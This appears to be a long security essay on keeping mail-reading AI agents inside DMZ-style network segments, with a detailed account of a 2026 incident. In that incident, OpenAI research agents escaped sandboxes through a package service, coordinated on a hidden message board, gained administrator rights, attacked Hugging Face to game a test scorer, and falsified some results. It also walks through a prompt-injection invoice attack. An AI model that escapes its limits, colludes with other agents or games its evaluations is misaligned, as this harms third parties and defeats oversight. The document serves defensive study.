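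The strict version, with no connections opened from the DMZ inward, suits an agent best. When only internal machines can open connections, the machine in the DMZ can respond to them but can't initiate contact with any internal machine or scan the network for a weak one. Its responses may still contain hostile data, so the program that collects them has to check them carefully.

### Why assume that an attacker will take over the agent

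Mail server operators plan for a flaw that lets an attacker in, and operators of mail-reading agents have a stronger reason to do the same. Attackers usually take over a mail server through a programming mistake, which its developers can fix. But they can hijack an agent with ordinary text, which it has to read to do its job, and no update reliably prevents this.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) concludes that developers have to combine injection defences with isolation and checks outside the model, because nothing enforces a boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* agrees, arguing from experience that the systems that survive in production are those whose builders assume the model will be fooled.

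Even low attack success rates support this assumption. In a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, according to figures Anthropic published in May 2026. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, that is about 63%.

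Real attempts aren't independent, so the 63% is only an illustration. The same formula gives a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, which is higher than Anthropic measured, even though the attackers in the test could learn from their failures. Some of the test's targets probably resist almost every attack. If the measured rate continued, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be between 40% and 46%. Even 40% is far too high for an agent that can spend money, because sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing.

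The attackers in the test could adapt, but an attacker who emails an invoice to a company often doesn't learn how the agent reacted. They can partly make up for this by practising first on commercial models, most of which anyone can buy access to.

### Who has applied the idea to agents

Few published designs connect DMZs with language models. *LLMZ+*, by Pawelek, Patel and colleagues, takes its name from "LLM" and "DMZ" but describes a filter. A second model reads every message to and from a customer-service agent and passes only those that fit the expected conversation. It scores each message's risk from 0 to 10, and the operator chooses the score at which to block.

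In tests with 71 messages, Pawelek and colleagues could reduce both kinds of error to zero, but the results depended on the cut-off. With the smallest guard model, the first malicious message got through at a cut-off of 6, and cut-offs of 9 and 10 let through too many to be safe. The attacks came from a public collection of prompts for misleading models, so they weren't designed to get past this guard. The researchers say the filter does nothing about weaknesses in the network.

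They compare a hijacked agent with access to many services to a compromised server on which the attacker can run commands. They warn that attackers often start lateral movement from such an agent, which means using one compromised system to reach others on the same network. Inner firewalls exist to prevent this, so their description of the threat is a better argument for a real DMZ than the filter is.

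CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from several other countries, covers the systems that run factories, power stations and other industrial sites. It recommends pushing data out of the industrial network for AI systems to use, so that they need no lasting access to that network. It also recommends routing any new connection for an AI system through the site's existing DMZ or a similar controlled entry point.

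That advice is about protecting industrial machinery from AI systems in general, not about agents that read mail from strangers, so the case for putting a mail-reading agent in a DMZ rests mainly on the comparison with mail servers. The comparison is good as far as the network goes, but a mail server only has to deliver messages, while the owner of an agent usually wants it to act on them.

### The lethal trifecta

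Willison calls the three conditions for data theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A successful injection can make an agent with all three leak data, but it can't cause a leak on its own if the agent's owner removes any one of them. An agent that reads strangers' mail is always exposed to untrusted content, so its owner has to remove one of the other two.

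The trifecta covers only theft of data. An agent that pays a false invoice loses money without leaking anything. To cover such cases, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third condition to include changing things as well as communicating. An agent may then have at most two of the three properties unless a person supervises it. For example, an agent that researches topics on the web has to read untrusted pages and send requests to any site, so its designers run the browser in a sandbox without the user's logins and limit the private information the agent gets.

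Handling an invoice involves all three properties, because it requires reading a stranger's document, comparing it with the company's private records and making a payment. No single agent should do all of this, so the job has to be divided.

### Splitting the agent into a reader and an actor

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent into two models, which he called the dual LLM pattern. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how it works. A quarantined model, the reader, processes untrusted text and has no tools. A privileged model, the actor, has the tools but never receives the text. If the actor needs an email address from a stranger's message, it calls the reader to extract it. The program stores the address under a name such as VAR, and the actor can then call a tool to send mail to VAR without the address entering its prompt.

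Separating the reader from the actor keeps injected instructions away from the actor, but it also prevents the actor from making decisions based on what the reader found. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (2025) gives the example of an agent that fixes software bugs. Under strict separation, the actor can't read the bug reports, so it can't know what to fix. The paper therefore lets the reader pass a few narrow kinds of data, such as the type of bug and its line number, because a number or a choice from a fixed list has no room for an instruction. It also applies this approach to a shopping agent and a calendar scheduler.

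A looser version lets the reader pass on a summary. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing agent security, includes a defence in which the reader summarises every tool result before the actor sees it. The reader's instructions forbid it to repeat long quotations, untrusted web addresses or anything that looks like a command. But a hijacked reader can still pass instructions on in its summary, just as a subagent can in its report. A summary therefore makes an attack harder but protects less well than a fixed set of fields, which leaves no space for the attacker's instructions.

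*WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) saves effort by sending only suspicious content to the reader and passing content labelled as trusted directly to the actor. This is convenient for agents that browse the web, but it makes the labels part of the security boundary, and trusted sites often carry comments or reviews from strangers. For a mailbox that anyone can write to, it is safer to send everything to the reader. Even a known supplier's address is weak evidence that a message is safe, because an attacker may have taken over the supplier's account.

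Some companies have built products that split work between agents in this way. ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes a system for approving staff access requests that uses several agents with different levels of clearance. However, Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* reported that no mainstream agent software had adopted the dual LLM pattern when the article appeared, so most developers would have to build the split themselves.

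A DMZ and a reader–actor split work well together. The split keeps outside text away from the part that can act, but if both parts run on one machine, a software flaw can give an attacker access to everything. The DMZ puts a firewall between the two parts.

### An agent that reads supplier invoices

Suppose a manufacturer receives invoices from suppliers as PDF attachments and wants an agent to prepare the payments. The whole system needs to read the invoices, check them against the company's orders and pay the right amounts.

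The mail gateway goes in the DMZ. It only receives mail from the internet, and the company's replies to suppliers leave through a different server. The reader's program, which runs the agent loop, goes on a second machine in the DMZ. It takes one invoice at a time from the gateway and starts each with a fresh prompt, so an instruction in one invoice can't affect the next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* recommends processing untrusted documents separately for the same reason.

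The reader's model has only two tools. One runs code in a sandbox, for instance to extract a table from a PDF. The other submits a finished record. The sandbox is a microVM with no network connection, and the program deletes it after each invoice. The microVM runs on its own machine in the DMZ, so an attacker who broke out of it would still be outside the internal network. The program also opens the PDFs there, because software that handles such a complicated format often has flaws.

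The reader's program can't directly contact the model service, which belongs to an outside company. A proxy on another machine in the DMZ forwards its requests and holds the key to the manufacturer's account. The proxy has the service's address in its settings, so the reader and its sandbox don't need to look up hostnames. The only credential on the reader's machine is a token for taking the next invoice from the gateway.

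The payment system, its credentials and the supplier file stay on the internal network. The collector also runs there. It is a small conventional program that fetches finished records from a store in the DMZ and checks that every field has the right form. It passes the records that pass this check to the actor, which compares them with orders and deliveries and proposes payments. For this job the actor can also be conventional software, because matching an invoice with an order doesn't require a language model, and a program without one isn't open to prompt injection.

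NIST's 2002 guide recommends drawing up a table of the traffic a company needs before anyone writes firewall rules. For the invoice system, it would look like this:

| Who opens the connection | To what | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Outside mail servers | Mail gateway (DMZ) | Delivering email |
| Reader's program (DMZ) | Mail gateway (DMZ) | Taking the next invoice, with no right to send or delete mail |
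| Reader's program (DMZ) | Code sandbox (DMZ) | Handing over the invoice and code, and getting results back |
| Reader's program (DMZ) | Model proxy (DMZ) | Sending the prompt and getting the model's output back |
| Model proxy (DMZ) | Model service (outside) | Forwarding the prompt with the company's own key |
| Reader's program (DMZ) | Record store (DMZ) | Adding one record for each invoice |
| Collector (internal) | Record store (DMZ) | Fetching finished records |
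| Collector (internal) | Actor (internal) | Passing on records with valid fields |
| Actor (internal) | Supplier, order and delivery files (internal) | Looking things up, with no right to change them |
| Actor (internal) | Payment system (internal) | Proposing a payment |
| Accounts staff (internal) | Payment system (internal) | Approving or rejecting a payment |
| Accounts staff (internal) | Mail gateway (DMZ) | Viewing the original invoice through a remote viewer |
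| Payment system (internal) | The company's bank | Making approved payments |
| Administrators' network (internal) | All machines in the DMZ | Installing updates, changing settings and collecting logs |

The firewalls refuse all other traffic. No connection in the table starts in the DMZ and ends on the internal network, and only the model proxy can open a connection from the DMZ to the internet. Traffic between machines in the DMZ also needs rules, because otherwise a hijacked reader could explore the other machines. *Guidelines on Electronic Mail Security* describes a separate network for administrators, with machines that can't pass traffic between it and their other connections. This stops an attacker from using the administrators' network as a way in.

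### A malicious invoice on its way through

An attacker breaks into a supplier's mailbox and sends an invoice from the supplier's real address. The PDF looks normal but contains hidden text with instructions for an AI agent. The gateway scans the file for malware and finds none. The reader's program opens the PDF in the sandbox and adds the extracted text to the prompt, and the model follows the hidden instructions.

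| What the attacker tries | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Send data to an outside server | It fails | The sandbox has no network, and the outer firewall accepts only the proxy's connection to the model service |
| Upload data to the attacker's account at the model service | It fails | The proxy uses the company's key and discards any other |
| Connect to the payment system | It fails | The inner firewall refuses connections from the DMZ |
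| Steal the payment credentials | It fails | The DMZ doesn't contain them |
| Change other suppliers' records | It fails if the attacker controls only the model | Each invoice has a fresh prompt and sandbox |
| Send instructions to the actor | It fails | The record has no field for free text |
| Raise the amount | It may fail | The actor can catch an amount that doesn't match the order |
| Replace the supplier's bank account | It gets through the DMZ | The record is well formed, and the collector was built to fetch it |

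The false bank account is the dangerous case because its number can have the right length and valid check digits, and so pass a format check. If the payment system uses the account in the record, the company pays the attacker even though both firewalls work as intended.

The attacker could have done the same thing without prompt injection by printing the false account openly on an invoice, because even an uncompromised reader would copy the number correctly. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that an agent's decision should depend only on the parts of untrusted data that are relevant to the task. That would improve a system that ranks products or scores applications. But a bank account is relevant to paying an invoice, so an agent that fully met this standard would still pass on a false one.

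The company has to stop this fraud inside its own network. The actor should pay only to the account in the supplier file and use the account number on the invoice only for comparison. If the two differ, an employee phones the supplier on a number the company already had, since the attacker may have put a false phone number on the invoice too. A new supplier has no account on file, so staff need to make the same call before the first payment.

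Hidden instructions give an attacker one advantage over an openly forged invoice, because they may cause the reading agent to submit a record that differs from the document a person would see. Staff who check a doubtful payment therefore need to see the original from the mail gateway rather than a copy or description from the agent.

Other harmful values, such as a database command in a field, need other defences. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) concludes that network rules do little against this kind of attack and that the application has to deal with it. Here the collector can reject an invoice number that contains anything except letters and digits, and use parameterised queries for whatever it stores. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* also recommends labelling untrusted data with its origin. A label on the account number would show a later program that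 it came from an invoice and that nobody has confirmed it.

The damage grows if the attacker takes over the reader's program itself, for instance through a flaw in the code that processes the sandbox's results. The attacker could then take waiting invoices from the gateway one by one and falsify a record for each. The inner firewall would still block access to the payment system, and the checks against the supplier file would still apply. Restarting the reader's machine from a clean copy every few hours would limit how long an attack could last. A sudden rise in mismatched accounts should also alert the staff.

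### When the agent needs internal data

Many useful agents need company data to understand what they read. The reader in this example might do better if it knew which orders were open, but it doesn't need to know, because the actor does the comparison with open orders. Many other jobs that seem to require internal data can be arranged the same way.

If the mail-reading agent needs internal data, the company can push a copy out to the DMZ, as CISA recommends for industrial data. The copy should be as small as possible, because a hijacked agent can see all of it. A list of supplier numbers would do little harm in an attacker's hands, but a list of open orders with their amounts would help the attacker write convincing invoices if there were a way to get the list out of the DMZ.

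A company could also permit one connection into the internal network, in line with CISA's 2023 advice on specified connections. The mail-reading agent might query an internal service to check whether an order number exists, and the service would return only "yes" or "no". A hijacked agent could still try one number after another, so the service would need to limit queries. The service would also become a target, since attackers could send it data of their choosing.

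Neither approach suits a general mail assistant. To answer a customer's complaint, the assistant has to read an outside message, look up the customer's history and write back, so a single reply involves all three parts of the trifecta. A calendar scheduler can manage with a date, a time and a list of people, but an answer to a complaint depends on the complaint's wording, which fixed fields can't convey. A person could check every reply before it goes out, but the studies of approval prompts suggest their attention would soon fade.

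A DMZ therefore suits mail whose useful content can be reduced to a form, such as invoices, delivery notices, meter readings and many kinds of application. Commenting on *Design Patterns*, Willison says that restricting agents in this way is an unpopular trade-off, but he considers it realistic because nobody has a complete solution to prompt injection.

### The model service as a way out

The mail-reading agent needs a model, and if that model is hosted, it is an approved route out of the DMZ. Every invoice goes to the model provider in normal use, so the company has to trust the provider with the contents. The Cowork leak showed that an attacker can also use an approved model service to send files to their own account, which is why the proxy supplies the API key.

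Checking the key isn't enough if the model service can do more than return text. Some services can search the web or fetch a page while they answer a request. A hijacked reader could turn on such a function, hide data in a page's address, and have the provider's servers request that page. The proxy should therefore accept only the prompt from the reader and build the rest of the request from a fixed template. To do this, the proxy needs to see the unencrypted request.

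The company could close this route by running a model on its own hardware, in a segment that accepts requests from the reader and opens no connections. This costs more and limits the company to models with downloadable weights, which may be easier to hijack. Easier hijacking would be a serious drawback in most systems, but it matters less here because the design already assumes that some attacks will succeed. Each successful attack can still produce a false record that someone has to catch.

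### The objection from zero trust

Some security specialists object to relying on zones at all. Under an approach called zero trust, a system checks the identity and permissions behind every request, wherever it comes from. Rose writes in the NIST publication *Zero Trust Architecture* that network location is "no longer seen as the prime component" of a resource's security. Staff work from home and company data sits in the cloud, so being on the internal network is little evidence that a request should be trusted.

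The objection is right that letting the payment system accept any request from the internal network is a common mistake. An infected laptop there could then do everything that the DMZ prevents the reader from doing. The invoice design can avoid this by requiring the collector to prove its identity to the record store, and by having the payment system accept proposals only from the actor and approvals only from named members of staff. The DMZ restricts the reader's access based on its location, but the design doesn't require the company to trust a machine because it is on the internal network.

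Strict identity checks could make the DMZ unnecessary only if every internal service checked every request correctly and so refused a hijacked reader without valid credentials. In practice, old printers and forgotten test servers often check nothing, and even a careful service can have a flaw that an attacker can exploit without logging in. The DMZ protects all of them by blocking the reader's connections to them. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* recommends both measures for agents, with firewalls that refuse access to internal addresses by default and explicit identity checks on administrative services. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) likewise argues for several layers of defence, with as few permissions as possible and a check on every access.

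Companies without a traditional internal network can use the same design. DoD accepts that a cloud environment separated from the rest of a company's systems may achieve a similar result to a DMZ. The rules about who may open which connection stay the same, but the cloud provider's software, rather than a physical firewall, enforces them.

### Keeping the rules strict

A DMZ's security depends on its inner firewall's rules. *Guidelines on Electronic Mail Security* lists this among the disadvantages, because a loose rule can let an attacker use the mail server against internal machines. An agent's users will keep wanting exceptions to those rules so that it can look up another database or send another kind of message, and each exception may seem reasonable when someone asks for it. NIST observed in 2002 that firewall rules tend to become more complicated with age as new needs and internal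 politics add to them.

NIST advised companies to review their firewall rules at least every quarter, both by reading the settings and by trying actions the rules should block. For the invoice system, a tester could send in a harmless invoice with instructions for the reader to contact two test servers, one on the internet and one on the internal network. Neither server should receive anything, even if the model follows the instructions. The tester should also send an invoice from a known supplier with a changed bank account, and check whether anyone phones the supplier to confirm the change.

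## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The reader in the invoice system can reach the outside world only through a proxy that forwards a single kind of request. OpenAI's research agents had a broadly similar setup. Many couldn't connect to the internet directly, but they could use internal services that could. In July 2026, agents gained internet access through one of these services, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

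OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and the agents attacked a real company while trying to pass the test. Nobody had hijacked them, but an agent following a stranger's instructions could have taken the same route.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and Hugging Face gave its own account. METR, which tests what AI models can do, sent two staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could remove confidential material from METR's report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

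### Containers with an internal package service

OpenAI put each agent run in its own container, with tools such as a command line and Python. It controlled network access separately, with rules that varied by task. For tasks that needed the web, a central service could fetch pages under OpenAI's rules.

Many tasks also required software packages, which programmers usually download from public registries. OpenAI's containers instead requested packages from Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet and kept copies. This arrangement is common because it gives a company one place to control downloads, and the containers never have to contact a public registry.

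Artifactory therefore had the internet connection that the containers lacked. It also served many containers, stored files that all of them could see, and accepted the same login from many of them. An agent that could misuse it might have been able to reach both the internet and other agents.

### How the package service became a message board

OpenAI has found files that agents left in Artifactory, the earliest from April 20. The next signs came from ordinary office and research tasks. On May 8, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive that it couldn't open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them, an attack called server-side request forgery, in which the attacker gets a server to make a request that the attacker can't make directly. The attempt failed but left a file behind.

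On May 12, another agent was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, so it left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and wrote their own. The shared login let them write files, so they didn't need a software flaw.

By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a request-forgery flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from the notes. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

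The notes weakened a protection that temporary containers normally provide. When a run ended, its container disappeared, but the agent's notes stayed in Artifactory for later agents to read. One agent's discovery could save hundreds of others from repeating the work.

### The alert of June 27 and the rebuild

On June 26, agents working on a benchmark called ExploitGym took control of Artifactory. ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks for a working attack on it. The agents instead found a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory renewed logins and used it to turn the shared login into an administrator's. They then installed extensions that let them run commands on the Artifactory server.

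The next day, a monitoring tool detected a scan for open services on the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for one another and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

The scan of OpenAI's own network, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, was probably the company's best chance to prevent the attack. A hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, which may be why the staff let it continue. But OpenAI's network was not the target the agents had been given.

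The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorised account and the agents' extensions. On July 5 and 6, the responders rebuilt the server, removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

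The rebuilt server still served many containers and could still contact the internet, the two features that had made it useful to the agents. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered. The company had also trained one of the models while the message board and the route to the internet were available, so the model may have learned to look for them and could have kept doing so after the rebuild.

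### Internet access on July 8 and a refused connection on July 9

Just after midnight UTC on July 8, an agent reached a public bug-tracking site through the rebuilt Artifactory. Later that day, agents started a new message board by writing messages in folder names. METR found that this required only the minimal permissions for installing packages. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

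On July 9, two agents independently gained administrator rights on the virtual machines that held their containers. One of them then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls, which were separate from the container, blocked the connection. The agent got around those controls by exploiting functions in Artifactory, which was allowed to make outside connections.

The outbound rule correctly blocked the virtual machine and permitted Artifactory, which needed outside access to fetch new packages. But it could not detect that Artifactory was now making a request for an agent that had just been blocked. Vercel's firewall had the same limitation when an approved server passed data on to an attacker.

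| Feature of Artifactory | Its legitimate purpose | How the agents misused it | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching files from the internet | Supplying new packages | Relaying requests to other sites | Offering a fixed set of packages that staff update separately |
| A store that many runs share | Avoiding repeated downloads | Leaving messages and files for one another | Giving each run its own store, or a store it cannot change |
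| One login for many runs | Simple setup | Writing notes, and later gaining administrator rights | Giving each run a read-only login that expires with it |
| Administrator functions and extensions | Maintenance by staff | Running commands on the server | Making these functions unreachable from agents' containers |

These changes have drawbacks. For example, an agent limited to a fixed set of packages can't install one that nobody anticipated. But each change would have closed a route even if nobody knew about a particular flaw beforehand. This matters because Artifactory turned out to have several flaws. Willison counted eight in JFrog's release notes that were credited to OpenAI staff.

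### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Once the agents had internet access, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. They first took over a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public, rather than attacking Hugging Face directly from OpenAI's network. The application ran in a container at Modal. The agents gained administrator rights inside that container and used it as a base. Modal says its own platform and isolation held.

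| Date (UTC) | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| July 9 | Took over the application at Modal |
| July 10 | Found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board |
| July 11, morning | Uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face worker return its own production credentials |
| July 11, afternoon | Ran their first command on a production worker, then spread to more workers |
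| July 11, around midnight | Used a worker's access to obtain a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters |
| July 12 | Started containers with broad privileges in connected clusters and downloaded a private benchmark file |
| July 13 | Copied private source code and proposed a change to one project before losing access |

A production worker here is a process that opens uploaded datasets and answers requests for their contents. Agents eventually ran code on 41 of these workers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the weaknesses as two ways for a malicious dataset to run code on a worker. The company's later timeline is more precise. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), one weakness made the worker return local files and the other let the agent run commands.

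The file-reading weakness alone gave an attacker credentials for other machines, because the readable files included secrets and tokens for Hugging Face's production systems. Agents had posted live credentials on their message board about 11 hours before they ran any command on a worker.

### Workers that opened strangers' files with production credentials in reach

OpenAI's first placement mistake was to connect its sandboxes to a service with a route out. Hugging Face's mistake was to give its workers valuable credentials and let them contact the systems that controlled its Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run containers), even though those workers had to open files from anyone with an account.

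An agent that controlled one worker could use these connections to gain administrator rights on the worker's host machine, then move on to the access-management tool and the clusters. OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running code in one worker to having administrator rights across several clusters in under 13 hours. *Every credential was a read*, an analysis by the access-control software vendor Delinea, quotes Hugging Face's admission that "we had wrongly provisioned that broker". The broker's shared credential carried administrator rights on every cluster it served.

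A DMZ would have put the workers on a network segment where they couldn't open connections to those internal systems. The workers would also have needed narrower credentials. A worker processing one dataset needs only to read it and return a result, so a token that permits only this and expires soon afterwards would have been of little use to the agents.

Hugging Face fixed both weaknesses, replaced the credentials and added stricter controls on what may run in its clusters. The stricter controls are likely to matter longest, because software that opens many complicated file formats will have other flaws, and the next attacker to exploit one will start with whatever network access and credentials the workers have.

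Filtering the workers' outgoing traffic by destination would not have stopped the agents from communicating with them. The agents left commands in a public dataset on Hugging Face, and a program they had planted on the workers read the commands and uploaded the results to the same place. The workers' job was to read datasets from Hugging Face, so a filter could not have blocked it without stopping their normal work. A check on which account and which dataset each worker could use might have caught the agents' traffic.

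The damage to customers was limited. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently connected with the benchmarks. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and nobody accepted the agents' proposed code change. Containment did little to limit the damage, since the agents had taken credentials for cloud accounts, source code and the company's messaging system. They were looking for information about a test, but a criminal with the same access could have gone after customers' private models or the software that other companies download.

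### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, the company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on July 16, it still didn't know which model had attacked it.

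OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about Artifactory. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored at another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its evidence included the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

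The alert of July 19 concerned a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Agents running a different unreleased model found key material that agents in earlier, completed runs had left in a readable part of Artifactory's store, and used it to regain administrator access.

On the same day, agents escaped from an Artifactory container to the host machine by adapting a published attack on a recent Linux kernel flaw. The strongest models in SandboxEscapeBench could usually exploit unpatched flaws of this kind. The agents then gained control of a cluster. They also used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's storage for passwords and keys.

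OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident, so testing it on the same incident will tend to overstate how well it works. OpenAI's earlier monitoring had also raised an alert on June 27, and people decided to let the run continue.

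### Impossible tasks and a model trained to persist

OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability. The agents also ran without the system prompts and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products.

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist with hard tasks and work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, normally with more safeguards.

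On many tasks, this persistence was unlikely to lead to a solution. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. These tasks aren't necessarily impossible, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked through the intended flaw. Agents with a larger budget for reasoning were also more likely to join the message board.

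Training had rewarded similar behaviour before. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored and copied it, and the training system scored this as a success. OpenAI found that such probing of the surrounding systems became more common over part of the research model's training.

OpenAI describes the incident as the result of a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That may be fair for an attack on this scale, but it began in less unusual circumstances. The agents of May 8 and May 12 were filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a scientific file. Office agents will often encounter a link they can't open or a file that somebody forgot to attach, and some of them will look for another way to get it.

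### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. METR, which read the agents' messages and reasoning, thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

An agent passes an ExploitGym task by submitting a secret flag, much as in SandboxEscapeBench. The agents had worked out how to generate these flags within hours of starting the message board. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and they attacked another company to get around that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day.

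METR had better evidence of motive than Hugging Face, which had to infer motive from the agents' actions. But METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to sort through the material, and warns that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reading about. METR also found that agents had falsified some results in about 7% of the records it examined, apparently all in small tests. Operators therefore need records that agents can't alter.

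METR says the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected the attack to help the group and were inclined to help other agents.

### What a production prompt changed

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for Codex could reduce this rate to less than 1% of what it was with the simpler prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

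That is a large reduction for a measure that takes little effort, and it suggests that the attack depended heavily on how OpenAI had set up the evaluation. But the figure is relative, so it doesn't give the number of attacks to expect from a large group of agents. One percent of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would be seven. They would have shared far fewer discoveries, but some of the main steps came from a single agent whose method the others copied.

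The result is also weak evidence about agents that an attacker hijacks through their input, because the test measured how often models overstepped on their own. Codex's prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, which can work well when the model has merely lost track of them. A prompt injection works against that encouragement, so a prompt that nearly eliminates overreach in this test could still fail under attack. An operator would need a separate test with hostile input.

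OpenAI's automatic review is more relevant to hijacked agents. A second model checks any tool call that needs extra permissions and can block it or refer it to the user. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. Because the reviewer checks the proposed action, it may catch a harmful one whether it came from the model itself or from untrusted input. But Anthropic's similar classifier missed some dangerous commands, and a reviewer can't check traffic that never passes through it.

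### The message board as untrusted input

The message board was the part of the incident closest to prompt injection. Agents found text from unknown authors in a package store, and many changed their behavior as a result. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received assignments traceable to one coordinating agent.

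METR suggests that agents may have taken these requests as instructions. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, which could explain why they responded so readily.

The messages on the board differed from a malicious email because they offered to help solve a problem the agents shared, while an attacker's email usually asks for something unrelated to the agent's task. The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure how often injections succeed. It does suggest that an agent can be easier to recruit when a message seems to come from another agent and serves a goal it already has.

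An operator listing the places where strangers' text can enter would probably include email, web pages and documents, but not the names of folders in a package store. Any service that several agents can write to belongs on that list, because an agent that has read a malicious document could use the service to pass the document's instructions to agents that never read the document.

The network restrictions were the same whatever an agent's reason for trying to leave, so a hijacked agent in one of OpenAI's containers would have found the same blocked connection and the same exploitable service. Most hijacked agents would have less time and less hacking skill than the research model, and their operators would have more safeguards on. But an agent would need less time and skill if its attacker had already found a flaw in the service.

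Willison quotes Hugging Face's related observation that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". A person could have found the same weaknesses, but agents can try many more paths and replace a failed one faster. They are therefore much more likely to find an indirect route that was too tedious for most human attackers.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute

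OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on July 23, stopped all its hacking evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by July 24. Fortune (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In each incident, Claude was supposed to break into a practice system, but it reached the open internet and compromised a real organisation's systems. The earliest incident was from April.

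Anthropic told the affected organisations on July 27. Neither of the two it could reach had noticed the intrusion. The models had their usual safety training, but for the tests Anthropic had turned off the extra safeguards against hacking.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to a mistake in the settings of a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that runs security tests for several AI developers. In early August, after The Information had revealed a similar incident, Meta confirmed that one of its models had got onto the internet in an Irregular test and exploited a flaw in another company's service (Fortune, 2026). Irregular, quoted in The News, called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed and said it involved no sandbox escape.

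On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so no boundary failed in that case either.

Only OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to reach the internet. A harmless test program that tried to contact an outside server should have revealed the mistake at Irregular. OpenAI's environment could have passed that test, because its controls refused a direct connection on July 9. A tester would also have had to attack the package service to find the route through Artifactory.

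## Designs that keep enforcement out of the agent's reach

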